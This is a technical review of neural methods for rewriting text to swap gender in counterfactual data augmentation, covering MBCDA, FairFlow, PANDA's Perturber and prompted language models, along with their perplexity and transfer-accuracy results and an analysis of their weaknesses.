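In *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, Tokpo and Calders (2022) added a classifier that steers the masked language model towards the wanted result. The system's main task was to make gendered text neutral, for example by changing "mothers working in the company" to "parents working in the company". It also rewrote Yelp reviews by women to look as if men had written them. It was not built for counterfactual augmentation.

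The design resembles that of *Mask and Infill* (2019), which changes a sentence's sentiment by hiding the words that express it and filling the gaps with a model that takes the target sentiment as an input. A pretrained classifier guides the training. Tokpo and Calders's version has four parts:

- A BERT classifier learns to separate biased from neutral text. LIME, a tool for explaining a classifier's decisions, then estimates how much each word contributed, and the system hides every word that scores above 0.1. No word list is involved.
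- A second BERT model, trained further on mask filling, produces a vector for each blank.
- A third BERT model turns the whole original sentence into a single vector. Its training rewards it for staying close to an ordinary encoding of the sentence, and also for making a bias detector classify the vector as neutral.
- A small decoder takes a weighted average of the blank's vector and the sentence's vector and predicts the missing word.

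The decoder's training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$$

The training loss has two terms. The first is small when the decoder predicts the right word, and the second is small when a classifier assigns the finished sentence to the target style. The setting *γ* controls the balance between them, and was 0.3 for neutral text and 0.7 for the reviews.

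Tokpo and Calders then removed parts of the system and repeated the review task. An unchanged text scores 100 for similarity. A separate classifier with 80% accuracy predicted the author's gender.

| Version | Similarity to original | Perplexity | Judged to be by a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 100 | 11.39 | 17.8% |
| Full system | 99.05 | 45.17 | 43.2% |
| Without the sentence vector | 96.62 | 45.72 | 84.2% |
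| Without the sentence vector or the classifier | 96.89 | 41.84 | 41.0% |

The last two rows directly show the limits of mask filling. Without the classifier, the share of reviews that passed as written by a man fell by half, while fluency improved. Tokpo and Calders explain that the model then tended to fill masks with plausible words rather than words that changed the style.

But the 84.2% is misleading, because in most cases that version had learned to replace the words that marked a woman's writing with one word, "pistol". The results passed the classifier, although the sentences made little sense. Adding the sentence vector restored the meaning but lowered the rate to 43.2%, barely above that of the version with no classifier.

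The published examples show other weaknesses. The model changed "my boyfriend ordered a beer" to "my wife ordered a beer", as intended, but it also changed "worth the extra money to stay here" to "worth the damn money to eat here". It had apparently learned that men swear more, and replacing "stay" with "eat" changed the meaning. On the neutral-text task, it changed "the man learned his lesson" to "the driver learned his lesson", leaving "his" in place.

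### One sentence through the MBCDA pipeline

MBCDA, the rewriter that Tokpo and Calders presented in 2023, gets the new gender from a word list. Once the list has changed most of the gendered words, the context favours the new gender, so the filler, which relies on context, usually puts the right word in each remaining blank.

The table shows each step applied to one invented sentence. The two errors in the second row match published ones, but all the intermediate outputs are illustrative and were not produced by the system.

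| Step | Illustrative result |
|---|---|
| Original | Laura earned her Bachelor of Science and taught herself Python. |
| Word-list swap | Anthony earned his Spinster of Science and taught herself Python. |
| ELECTRA checks each word | It flags "Spinster" and "herself". |
| Masking | Anthony earned his [blank] of Science and taught [blank] Python. |
| BART fills the blanks | Anthony earned his Bachelor of Science and taught himself Python. |
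| BERT classifies the gender | The original is female and the new text is male, so the pair is kept. |

The swap uses the word list and names intervention of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, which Tokpo and Calders applied to Wikipedia text. The list has no entry for "herself".

**Flagging.** ELECTRA is a language model that detects replaced words. To train it, Clark, Luong and colleagues (*ELECTRA*, 2020) hid about 15% of the words or word pieces in each text and had a small masked language model fill them in. ELECTRA was trained to predict whether each word in the result was the original. After training, they discarded the small model and kept the detector. A bad swap resembles the errors in this training because both put a wrong word into an otherwise normal sentence.

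For each position *t* in a text *x*, ELECTRA computes a raw score called a logit, here *a*, and converts it into a probability:

$$D(x,t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

MBCDA flags a word when its ELECTRA logit is above 0, which means ELECTRA assigns a probability of more than one half that the word is a replacement. Tokpo and Calders used this default threshold without tuning it. A higher threshold would miss more bad swaps, while a lower one would send more good words to be rewritten.

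BERT could find bad swaps by hiding each word in turn and checking its probability, but that would take a separate calculation for every word, whereas ELECTRA checks the whole text at once. BERT also gives an unusual surname a low probability even when it is correct, because many other names would fit. ELECTRA only predicts whether the name looks out of place.

These models split rare words into pieces. In an example from Tokpo and Calders, the swap produces "The men are duchesses", and the model divides "duchesses" into "duchess" and "es". If ELECTRA flagged only "duchess" and the program replaced only that piece, the new word would end in a stray "es". The program therefore replaces all the pieces of a flagged word with a single blank.

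The right replacement may have more or fewer pieces than the original word, so the model filling the blank must also predict the replacement's length. BERT predicts exactly one piece per blank, but BART (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) can vary the length because it was trained to restore text in which a single blank could stand for several words, one word or nothing. BART writes its output from left to right, so what it puts in the second blank can depend on what it put in the first. MBCDA uses the released BART model for this step without further training.

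BART fills each blank without access to the word the list removed. "Master of Science" fits the first blank as well as "Bachelor of Science", and "taught students Python" is as grammatical as "taught himself Python". The finished rewriter, MBCDA, makes an error of this kind in one of its published outputs. In the original, Amy received a Bachelor of Nursing. The word list changed this to "Spinster of Nursing", and MBCDA produced "his Master of Nursing", which reads well but is the wrong degree. Giving BART the original text, or offering the original word as a candidate, would probably prevent many such errors.

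A BERT classifier trained to recognise gender then filters out any text that still has its original gender. This removes failed swaps and swaps that the repair undid. For example, if a swapped text has "she" beside an unchanged "Mark", ELECTRA may flag "she" and BART may change it back to "he". The filter cannot detect a wrong degree or other change of meaning.

### Which of these models are masked language models

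MBCDA uses BERT, a masked language model, only to classify gender, not to fill blanks. ELECTRA is trained with the help of a small masked language model, but it only gives a yes-or-no output for each word and cannot propose a replacement. BART does fill blanks, and its encoder uses the words on both sides of them, but it produces text word by word like a GPT-type model, so it is better described as a close relative of masked language models. Of Tokpo and Calders's three systems, only the one from 2022 uses BERT's own mask filling to choose new words.

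### Could the repair put stereotypes back?

In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) measured gender bias in BERT and three related models, using the probabilities the models assigned to gendered words in sentences about professions. Lower scores mean less bias, and the base version of BERT scored 1.27 for "he" and "she" and 2.51 for "his" and "her".

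Such results suggest that a filler may put stereotypes into counterfactual text, though this effect has not been observed. Suppose the list changes "Paula worked as a midwife" to "Paul worked as a midwife". The new sentence is correct and is the kind that augmentation is meant to supply. But "midwife" is less common with a man's name, so ELECTRA might flag it, and BART might replace it with "doctor". The gender filter would accept the result because Paul is still a man. The rewriter would then learn from this training pair to change a person's job along with their gender.

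The filter could have a similar effect. Tokpo and Calders trained their gender classifiers on Bias in Bios, where most nurses are women. If the classifier treats "nurse" as a sign that a text is about a woman, the filter may discard some correct texts about male nurses. The effect is probably small when a text contains clear pronouns.

None of this shows that the problem is common. ELECTRA's threshold is fairly high for a merely unusual word to reach. Tokpo and Calders published no example of a job changed in this way, but they did not count such changes. A simple test would be to compare the occupation words in the training pairs before and after the repair.

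Hossain and colleagues also reduced bias in the models they tested by training them further on gender-balanced text made with counterfactual augmentation. BERT's score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. A developer could do the same with ELECTRA and BART before using them for repair, and ordinary word-list swaps might be good enough to create the training text.

### Training the rewriter on the repaired pairs

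The pipeline produces parallel data, pairs of an original text and its corrected counterfactual. Tokpo and Calders use these pairs to train a second copy of BART as a rewriter that takes a whole text and outputs its gender-changed version. The trained rewriter works without the list, ELECTRA or the filter.

The reason for this extra stage is that a rewriter learns from many examples that names, pronouns and role nouns change together, and can apply that pattern to words that were not on the list. In the published output, the rewriter changes "Mark" to "Helen", where the list-based method left the name unchanged, and "Ms. Eddo-Lodge" to "Mr. Eddo-Lodge".

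Training combines two losses with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{generator}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{discriminator}}$$

The generator loss measures how well the rewriter reproduces the target text. If *X* is the original text and *Y* the counterfactual, with words or word pieces *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{generator}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P(y_t \mid Y_{<t}, X)$$

Here *Y*₍<t₎ stands for the part of the target before position *t*. At each position, the rewriter predicts the next word from the original text and the correct beginning of the target. If the correct word is "himself", it adds about 0.11 to the loss when the rewriter gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

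The generator loss treats every target as correct, including those with errors that ELECTRA missed. If "herself" remains beside "Anthony" in a target, the loss rewards the rewriter for copying the mistake.

The second loss is meant to counter this. It comes from a discriminator, a small network that Tokpo and Calders first trained to predict a text's gender and then froze, so that its weights no longer change. Despite the name, it does a different job from ELECTRA's detector. Its loss is

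$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{discriminator}} = -\log P(\bar{g} \mid \bar{z})$$

where *ḡ* is the target gender and *z̄* is a summary of the rewriter's output, averaged over all positions. The loss is small when the discriminator is confident that the output has the new gender.

Because of the averaging, one leftover "herself" in a long text that is otherwise about a man probably has little influence on this loss. The discriminator would already classify the text as male with near certainty. This loss should help more when a target leaves much of the gender unchanged.

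### Why the discriminator reads scores instead of words

Training adjusts each of the rewriter's weights according to how a tiny change in that weight would change the loss. This fails if the rewriter passes on only the word it chooses. If its logits are 4.1 for "himself" and 3.9 for "herself", it outputs "himself", and a tiny change in the weights doesn't alter that choice. A discriminator that received only the chosen word would then produce the same output as before, so there would be no information about which way to adjust the weights.

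Tokpo and Calders considered three ways round this:

- **Soft sampling**, which they had used in 2022, replaces the chosen word with a weighted mixture of words. They found it less effective.
- **Hidden states** are the rewriter's internal vectors. A discriminator could take these as input, but their meaning shifts as the rewriter learns, and a frozen discriminator cannot adapt to the shift.
- **Logits** are the scores that the rewriter gives to every word in its vocabulary before it chooses one. MBCDA uses these.

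Logits change smoothly with the weights, so training can use them. Each logit also belongs to a fixed vocabulary word, so the score for "himself" still refers to that word after the rewriter has changed. Logits also contain information about the words that were not chosen. If "himself" has a logit of 4.1 and "herself" has 3.9, "himself" has a probability of only 55%, ignoring all other words. With logits of 9 and 1, it would be nearly certain. The rewriter outputs "himself" in both cases, but the discriminator receives different input and can push the rewriter further from "herself" in the first case.

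This setup still scores only gender, so on its own it could reward another substitution like "pistol". The generator loss guards against that by tying the output to a specific target sentence.

Tokpo and Calders found a few cases in which the rewriter still repeated the word list's mistakes. They also saw a trade-off in training. As the rewriter got better at handling words outside the list, it also picked up the list's ungrammatical patterns more easily.

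### FairFlow's list from a single pair

MBCDA depends on a hand-compiled word list. For *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders built a list automatically from the single pair "she" and "he". The method could also help with attributes that have no list. Starting from "catholic" and "muslim", it produced a rewriter that changed a conversion to Roman Catholicism into a conversion to Sunni Islam.

BERT represents each occurrence of a word as a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. To find gendered words, Tokpo and Calders collected these vectors for occurrences of "she" and "he" in Wikipedia and trained a small classifier to tell the two apart. They then ran the classifier on the other words in the corpus. A word such as "aunt" should have vectors similar to those of "she". They listed a word as a candidate if the classifier was confident enough about even one of its occurrences.

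This rule also lets in some neutral words. For example, a job title that BERT associates with women might qualify because of a single sentence. Tokpo and Calders say this does no harm, because the next stage finds no counterpart for neutral words.

**Separating gender from the rest of the meaning.** To turn "king" into "queen", the system has to change the gender in the word's vector and keep the royalty. In BERT's vectors, a concept is usually spread over many numbers, so there is no single number to change. FairFlow uses a network designed for images, from *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020). The network converts a vector into another of the same length in which a chosen concept occupies only certain positions. It is invertible, so it can convert any edited vector back without losing information.

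To train it, Tokpo and Calders give the network *T* pairs of vectors, *z*₁ and *z*₂, from words of the same gender. Let *K* be the first *k* positions of the converted vector and *R* the remaining ones. Written out, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = {} & \lVert T(z_1)\rVert^2 + \lVert T(z_2)_R\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert T(z_2)_K - \sigma T(z_1)_K\rVert^2}{1-\sigma^2} \\ & - \log\lvert\det T'(z_1)\rvert - \log\lvert\det T'(z_2)\rvert\end{aligned}$$

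The fraction rewards the network for giving the two words similar values in *K*, but not in *R*. The number *σ*, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the values in *K* should match. Two words like "aunt" and "queen" have little in common except gender, so over many pairs the network learns to put gender into *K* and everything else into *R*. The last two terms measure how much the network stretches or shrinks the space around each vector. Without them, the network could make the loss small by turning every vector into zeros.

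Esser and colleagues also proposed the method that sets how many positions to reserve for gender. It measures how strongly the numbers in paired vectors correlate and gives a concept more positions when the correlation is stronger. They tested it on pictures of coloured digits, using two networks that each represented a picture with 64 numbers. For the network trained to reproduce the whole picture, the method assigned 19 positions to colour and 12 to the digit. For the one trained only to recognise the digit, it assigned 11 to colour and 22 to the digit.

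To swap a word's gender, FairFlow replaces the word's values in *K* with the average values for words of the other gender. As an invented example, suppose the network converts "king" to (0.9, 2.0, −0.3) and only the first position holds gender. If female words average −1.1 in that position, the edited vector is (−1.1, 2.0, −0.3). The network converts this back into a BERT vector, which should now correspond to "queen".

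BERT gives the same word a different vector in every sentence, so a word's occurrences can produce different counterparts. FairFlow chooses by vote, keeping the most frequent counterpart for each word. The result is another fixed list, without the information about context that BERT supplied, so it has the same weakness as a manual list when a word has two meanings. For example, the published list changes "count" to "countess", which is right for a nobleman but would turn "every vote should count" into "every vote should countess".

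### What is on the automatic list

A person would have chosen many of the pairs that Tokpo and Calders publish, such as "nephew" and "niece". Their list includes "himself" and "herself", which the manual list lacks, and pairs "handsome" with "beautiful", which a person might not think of. It has no entry for "bachelor", so "Bachelor of Science" would be left unchanged.

Other entries are wrong. "Human" becomes "female", which would turn "human rights" into "female rights" if applied literally, and "ap" becomes "her". Tokpo and Calders expected neutral words like these not to receive counterparts. "Gentleman" becomes the plural "ladies", and "widow" becomes "man". Peter, Robert and Maximilian all become Mary, the sort of lopsided matching that Hall Maudslay and colleagues designed their names intervention to avoid. A person could correct most of these entries in a few minutes, so a sensible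 compromise would be to generate the list automatically and then check it by hand.

The method also leaves out any word that BERT splits into pieces, such as "duchesses". Rare words and names are the most likely to be split, and people compiling a list are also most likely to forget them.

FairFlow handles names by adding the names intervention, whose pairs are based on American name statistics. It therefore needs more human-made data than the single pair "she" and "he".

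### Repair in FairFlow

FairFlow substitutes words from its list and repairs the result in the same way as MBCDA. ELECTRA flags unlikely words, the program hides them, and BART fills the blanks. Unlike MBCDA, FairFlow has no gender classifier to remove failed swaps and no discriminator, so its rewriter trains on the generator loss alone. Version 1 uses the manual list of Hall Maudslay and colleagues, and version 2 uses the automatic one. Comparing the two versions shows how the automatic list affects the results, and comparing version 1 with a rewriter trained on unrepaired swaps shows the effect of the repair.

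### How far the repair can reach

Both MBCDA and FairFlow start from the output of a word list, so they extend the list more than they replace it. The list determines the initial swaps, and the language models then correct some of the resulting errors.

ELECTRA can only detect words that clash with their surroundings, such as "spinster" before "of Science" or "herself" after "Anthony". But a gendered word that the list missed may still fit its new surroundings. If the swap leaves a rare first name unchanged and puts "she" after it, ELECTRA may flag nothing, because the name was rare or absent in its training data. The name then keeps its old link to the job. MBCDA also left "feminists" unchanged in the Jigsaw comment where the word list had missed it, because nothing in the sentence made the word look wrong.

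Two edits to the manual list would also have fixed the sentence about Laura, so the case for neural repair depends on errors that nobody has foreseen and words with no single correct replacement.

Context-CDA, a more recent pipeline from Parihar and colleagues, also starts by using a word list to swap the gendered words in a collection of news commentary. A larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then rephrases each sentence with more context. This is meant to make the text more varied and closer to natural writing, because training on plain swaps can make a language model worse at predicting ordinary text.

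The next step removes sentences that may be too difficult for the smaller model being debiased. The program generates several rephrasings of each sentence and groups those with the same meaning, counting two as the same if each implies the other. It then uses the smaller model's probabilities to calculate how uncertain the meaning is, and discards the most uncertain sentences, for example the top 30%. This filter could remove some garbled swaps, but it does not test for gender, so a fluent rephrasing that had reverted to the original gender could pass. MBCDA's classifier is meant to detect such reversions.

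## How good the rewritten text is

A gender-swapped copy should read naturally, present the person as the new gender throughout and keep everything else the same. In their studies of MBCDA (2023) and FairFlow (2024), Tokpo and Calders measured naturalness with perplexity and the change of gender with gender transfer accuracy. Neither metric measures whether the rest of the text stayed the same.

### Perplexity and gender transfer accuracy

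To calculate perplexity, a language model reads a text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of *n* words *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 40 means the model predicted the words about as well as if it had chosen each one from 40 equally likely words. Lower scores mean more predictable text, which usually has fewer grammatical errors. But a single error has little effect on the score of a long text. If "herself" gets a probability of 0.005 where "himself" would have got 0.5, the perplexity of a 100-word biography rises by less than 5%.

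The measure is also slightly biased against good counterfactuals. The scoring model was GPT-2 in 2024 and a smaller version in 2023, and both learned from ordinary text, where "nurse" appears more often near "she" than near "he". A correct rewrite that changes a female nurse to a male one should therefore have a slightly higher perplexity than the original.

Gender transfer accuracy comes from a BERT classifier that predicts a text's gender. The score for each text is

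$$1 - P(\text{original gender} \mid \text{rewritten text})$$

and the published figures are percentages over all the texts. With a perfect classifier, unchanged texts would score 0% and complete swaps 100%. The classifier is nearly perfect on biographies but much weaker on the Jigsaw comments, where unchanged text scored 21.3% in the 2023 study. If it does equally badly on swapped comments, even a flawless rewriter would score only about 79%.

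### MBCDA and FairFlow against word lists

The 2023 study compared MBCDA with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' word list, both with and without their names intervention. For the biographies, it also included the simple swaps from the Bias in Bios dataset, which change few words and no names.

| Text | Biographies: perplexity | Biographies: transfer | Jigsaw: perplexity | Jigsaw: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
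| Original | 56.6 | 0.0% | 100.8 | 21.3% |
| Swaps supplied with the dataset | 60.8 | 99.1% | – | – |
| Word list without names | 72.8 | 98.4% | 104.6 | 74.7% |
| Word list with names | 59.8 | 98.7% | 109.5 | 75.7% |
| MBCDA | 59.7 | 99.0% | 92.8 | 76.3% |

On the biographies, MBCDA and the list with names perform almost equally well. Adding names to the list improved fluency far more than replacing the list with a neural rewriter did. Unchanged names don't fully explain the score of 72.8, because the swaps supplied with the dataset also leave names unchanged and score 60.8. On the Jigsaw comments, adding names made fluency worse, and MBCDA performs clearly better.

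Transfer scores on the biographies differ little between methods, and the crudest method scores highest. Bias in Bios infers gender from pronouns, so a classifier trained on it can rely on "he" and "she", and any method that changes these will score close to 100%. A biography that puts "herself" beside "Anthony" can easily count as a successful transfer.

For FairFlow, Tokpo and Calders added a third collection, descriptions of cases at the European Court of Human Rights (ECHR). They also tested a rewriter trained on the word list's swaps without any repair. The perplexities cannot be compared with those from 2023 because the scoring model was different.

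| Text | Biographies: perplexity | Biographies: transfer | Jigsaw: perplexity | Jigsaw: transfer | ECHR: perplexity | ECHR: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0 | 0.04% | 69.7 | 16.0% | 32.9 | 36.1% |
| Word list with names | 43.5 | 98.6% | 76.4 | 79.0% | 33.7 | 75.1% |
| Rewriter trained on unrepaired swaps | 47.6 | 98.7% | 83.8 | 78.5% | 39.9 | 71.1% |
| FairFlow version 1 (manual list) | 42.8 | 98.9% | 65.8 | 78.0% | 33.7 | 74.7% |
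| FairFlow version 2 (automatic list) | 39.9 | 98.5% | 64.0 | 70.7% | 33.3 | 76.5% |

Both versions of FairFlow produce text at least as fluent as word-list swapping does on every collection. Version 2 has the lowest perplexity of all the rewriting methods, but its transfer accuracy on Jigsaw is 8 points below that of the word list. Version 1 uses the same repair and loses only 1 point, so Version 2's automatically built list probably causes the larger drop. Tokpo and Calders concluded that building the list automatically does not materially harm transfer, which fits the results on the biographies and court cases better than those on the Jigsaw comments.

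The ECHR column also shows how rough the transfer measure is. Unchanged cases score 36.1%. If the classifier were equally accurate on swapped text, a perfect rewriter would score about 64%, yet every method scored over 70%. Neither study reports how much its scores vary between training runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

### Rewrites more fluent than the originals

Some rewrites have a lower perplexity than the human text they came from. FairFlow version 2 scores 39.9 on the biographies, against 41.0 for the originals, and MBCDA scores 92.8 on Jigsaw, against 100.8. Changing only gender should not make text more predictable, so the rewriters must have changed other things too. Some of this may be harmless, such as replacing an unusual name with a common one. MBCDA's published output contains more serious changes:

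| Original | MBCDA's rewrite |
|---|---|
| "enjoys challenging himself and trying new things" | "enjoys challenging herself to explore new things and trying new things" |
| "create music himself and also become a DJ" | "create music and also become a DJ" |
| "Bachelor of Nursing" | "Master of Nursing" |
| "I couldn't read an article" | "I didn't even read an article" |
| "so called 'Conservatives'" | "so called 'libertarians'" |

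The last change shows that a rewrite can become more fluent but less faithful. The comment's next sentence mentions a man who "fancies himself a 'Libertarian'", so repeating that word makes the text more predictable, but the comment now attacks a different group. MBCDA also corrected capitalization, changing "dumb people" at the start of a comment to "Dumb people". Tokpo and Calders thought that grammatical and typing mistakes might explain the high perplexity of the original comments, and a rewriter that corrects such mistakes gets a better perplexity score without improving the gender swap.

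Even harmless tidying could affect a classifier. In the earlier example of 90 female and 10 male nurses, 90 of the 100 nurse texts with "he" are rewritten copies after augmentation, compared with only 15 of the 100 surgeon texts with "he". If the copies are recognisably tidier, a classifier could learn that "he" in untidy text means a surgeon. Real biographies resemble the originals, so the old bias would return. Word-list swapping also leaves recognisable marks, such as "Spinster of Science". Neither study tested for this effect.

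A score from *PRISM-$\Delta$* (2026) would detect some of the lost content. It is for a different task, in which a language model follows an instruction to make the pronouns in a biography gender-neutral. If the original contains *n* uses of "she" or "he" and *r* remain afterwards, the score is

$$\frac{n-r}{n} \times \frac{\lvert \text{content words in both texts} \rvert}{\lvert \text{content words in the original} \rvert}$$

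A rewrite that changed every pronoun but lost 10 of 100 content words would score 0.9. Changing "Bachelor" to "Master" would lower the score slightly, but adding the phrase about exploring new things would not, because the second fraction counts only missing words.

### One kind of classifier as filter and judge

A BERT gender classifier scores the finished rewriter, and it is similar or possibly identical to the one that filters MBCDA's training pairs. Tokpo and Calders trained both the filter and the scoring classifier on Bias in Bios, so the two probably have the same weaknesses. If both give little weight to "herself", the filter keeps pairs in which that word is wrong, and the scoring classifier then gives a high score to a rewriter that makes the same error. In their earlier experiment with restaurant reviews, the word "pistol" was enough for a text to be classified as a man's writing,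 which shows that text can score well without being good.

The overlap probably did not raise the published scores by much. FairFlow version 1, which has no filter or discriminator, scored 98.9% on the biographies, compared with 99.0% for MBCDA. A larger problem is that no outside readers judged the text. Tokpo and Calders list the lack of a formal human evaluation among MBCDA's limitations, and for FairFlow they relied on the same automatic measures and their own reading of samples.

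### The ablations, and a conflict between the two studies

To find out which parts of MBCDA matter, Tokpo and Calders retrained it with some of them removed.

| Version of MBCDA | Biographies: perplexity | Biographies: transfer | Jigsaw: perplexity | Jigsaw: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.7 | 99.0% | 92.8 | 76.4% |
| No discriminator | 59.2 | 98.5% | 84.2 | 75.2% |
| No gender filter | 60.9 | 99.0% | 88.1 | 75.6% |
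| No discriminator or filter | 54.7 | 98.6% | 80.3 | 74.9% |
| Unrepaired swaps, with discriminator | 69.3 | 66.4% | 149.9 | 50.3% |
| Unrepaired swaps, no discriminator | 68.7 | 50.9% | 150.1 | 50.9% |

The discriminator and the filter make little difference. Removing both lowers transfer by 0.4 points on the biographies and 1.4 on Jigsaw, and the text becomes more fluent. Repair appears essential, because without it the rewriter often fails to change the gender at all.

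The FairFlow study contradicts this. Its rewriter trained on unrepaired swaps corresponds to the last row because it has no discriminator, but it reached 98.7% on the biographies instead of 50.9%. Even the version with a discriminator reached only 66.4% in 2023.

The 2024 figure is much more plausible. The word list's output scores 98.7% in the 2023 study, and a rewriter that learned to imitate that output should score about the same. Errors such as "Spinster of Science" would make its text worse, but they don't explain why it would leave half the biographies unchanged. The missing filter cannot explain the failure either, since the version with repair but no filter or discriminator scored 98.6%.

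Something probably went wrong in training or evaluating the 2023 baseline. The biography results table also probably contains a copying error, because the word-vector bias scores for the two unrepaired versions match those for the two unfiltered versions to three decimal places.

Repair improved fluency in both studies, and this was its main effect in the 2024 results. There, it lowered the trained rewriter's perplexity from 47.6 to 42.8 on the biographies and from 83.8 to 65.8 on Jigsaw, while transfer changed by no more than 0.5 points on either. Training a rewriter was not enough by itself in the 2024 results, because the one trained on unrepaired swaps was less fluent than the plain word list on all three collections.

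### Comparison with rewrites by people

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, had 524 crowdworkers write the counterfactuals. Their dataset, PANDA, contains 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten texts. The originals came from books, Wikipedia, film reviews and collections of questions and other language tasks. About 70% of the rewrites change gender, and the others change race or age.

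Each text passed through three workers. One marked the words that indicate gender, race or age, another recorded which group each word refers to, and a third rewrote the text for a new group, changing as little as possible. Four experts checked 300 of the results and found them of relatively high quality. When several workers rewrote the same text, they agreed on 95% of the words, though most words should stay the same anyway.

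Qian and colleagues used the pairs to train the Perturber, a version of BART with 406 million parameters. Its input consists of a word that refers to the person to be changed, the target group, a separator and the full text. It learns the distribution

$$P(\tilde{s} \mid s, w, a)$$

where *s* is the text, *w* the chosen word, *a* the target group and *s̃* the rewrite. The chosen word identifies the person whose references should change. In one example, the text is about Queen Victoria, the chosen word is "her" and the target is "man". The Perturber produces "King Victor" and changes Victoria's pronouns throughout, but her mother remains a mother and Albert remains a husband.

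The output in this example matches the human rewrite exactly, including the change from "sympathised" to the American "sympathized", so the text may have been in the training data. Other examples contain small errors, such as "A 'Asian Austin Powers?'" where the worker wrote "An".

To test the Perturber, Qian and colleagues compared its output with human rewrites, using BLEU as one of three measures. BLEU is a score out of 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share:

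$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, *p*₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. The factor *B* lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The comparison included two rule-based tools, AugLy and TextFlint.

| System | BLEU (higher is better) | ROUGE-2, overlap of word pairs (higher is better) | Word edits needed to match the human version |
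|---|---|---|---|
| Perturber | 86.7 | 90.9 | 5.20 |
| AugLy | 80.6 | 87.2 | 7.88 |
| TextFlint | 72.3 | 78.3 | 9.25 |

The Perturber's output needed about a third fewer corrections than AugLy's. The BLEU scores are harder to interpret because most of each text should stay the same. One wrong word in the middle of a 20-word sentence gives a BLEU of about 86, so a program that changed nothing would get that score if only that word needed changing. BLEU also penalises good alternatives. Qian and colleagues accept both "King Jacob" and "King Victor" for Queen Victoria, but only one of them can match the reference.

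The comparison favours the Perturber in two ways. It was trained on rewrites from the same project that supplied the test, so unlike the rule-based tools, it could learn the workers' habits. The task was also to change references to only one person, so a tool that swaps every gendered word loses points for changing references to other people.

AugLy and TextFlint are also weaker than the best word-list methods. In one published example, the original text is "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". AugLy wrote "kiss him friends cheek", an error that part-of-speech tags would normally prevent, and TextFlint changed nothing. The Perturber wrote "his friends cheek" and kept the final "her" for the friend. The Perturber study does not include the names intervention, and Tokpo and Calders left the Perturber out of their tests because it has a different aim, so neither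 study directly compares the Perturber with a good word list.

The Perturber also depends on a word list, because it only rewrites texts that contain a listed word. A program finds the listed words in each text, picks one of them and a new group at random, and passes both to the Perturber. A text whose only sign of gender is an unlisted name therefore stays unchanged. But once the program finds a listed word, the Perturber can also change unlisted words that refer to the same person.

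### Prompted language models as rewriters

A general-purpose language model can rewrite text from an instruction, with no training pairs. In the FairFlow study, Tokpo and Calders tried this with ChatGPT and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They published samples but no scores. The table shows the results for the biography of the beauty queen Christina, which later spells her name Kristina.

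| Method | Titles | First name | Second spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Miss Ukraine-Earth, Miss Earth | Christina | Kristina |
| Word list with names | Miss Ukraine-Earth, Miss Earth | Joe | Gilbert |
| Rewriter trained on unrepaired swaps | Miss Ukraine-Earth, Miss Earth | Joe | Alberto |
| FairFlow version 2 | Mr Ukraine-Earth, Mr Earth | "he" | Irving |
| ChatGPT | Mr. Ukraine-Earth, Mr. Earth | Christian | Christian |
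| Llama 3 | Mister Ukraine-Hero, Mister Hero | Christopher | Christopher |

ChatGPT's version is the best. It treats the two spellings as one person's name, chooses a replacement close to the original and keeps the competitions recognisable. Llama 3 also uses a consistent name, but it invents competitions. FairFlow avoids a clash between two names only because it replaces the first with a pronoun.

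ChatGPT skipped some names, which occasionally made other texts ungrammatical, but Tokpo and Calders did not count how often. The models were from 2024, and a few samples from them are weak evidence about what a current model would do.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of a system that makes more limited use of language models. The system finds gendered words with a list of 142 pairs and skips sentences that contain a year or a political or historical term. A language model picks the replacement word in 80% of cases, and the system picks at random in the rest. A language model then checks whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually plausible.

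One person judged 100 sentences from this system and 100 from a simpler word-list method, and approved 77% of the system's decisions and 40% of the word-list method's. That difference is far too large to be due to the choice of sentences. But the word-list method was unusually poor, because it picked a random word of the right grammatical type from the other gender's list, so "brother" might become "bride" instead of "sister". Hall Maudslay and colleagues' list has fixed pairs and would not make that error.

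The 77% also includes cases where the system correctly left a sentence unchanged. The system changed 16% of the sentences with gendered words, compared with 38% for the simpler method, so some of its advantage comes from making fewer changes.

Görge and colleagues excluded names from their list. As a result, in a published sentence that begins "jackson had a message for his friend", both methods changed "his" to "her" but kept "jackson". The system also processes sentences separately and puts the changed ones back into their documents, so a person can be "she" in one sentence and "he" in the next.

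*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) tested prompted rewrites by training a classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy gap between genders fell from 7.2% to 1.9%. The paper attributes this to the rewrites' more varied wording and concludes that they work better than simple pronoun swapping, but its own table shows a smaller gap, 0.7%, for the simple swaps.

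### Cost and predictability

Tokpo and Calders objected to ChatGPT's cost but gave no prices. The cost depends heavily on the size of the collection. If the nearly 400,000 texts in Bias in Bios average 100 tokens (words or word pieces) each, a model would read about 40 million tokens and write about as many. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost about $80.

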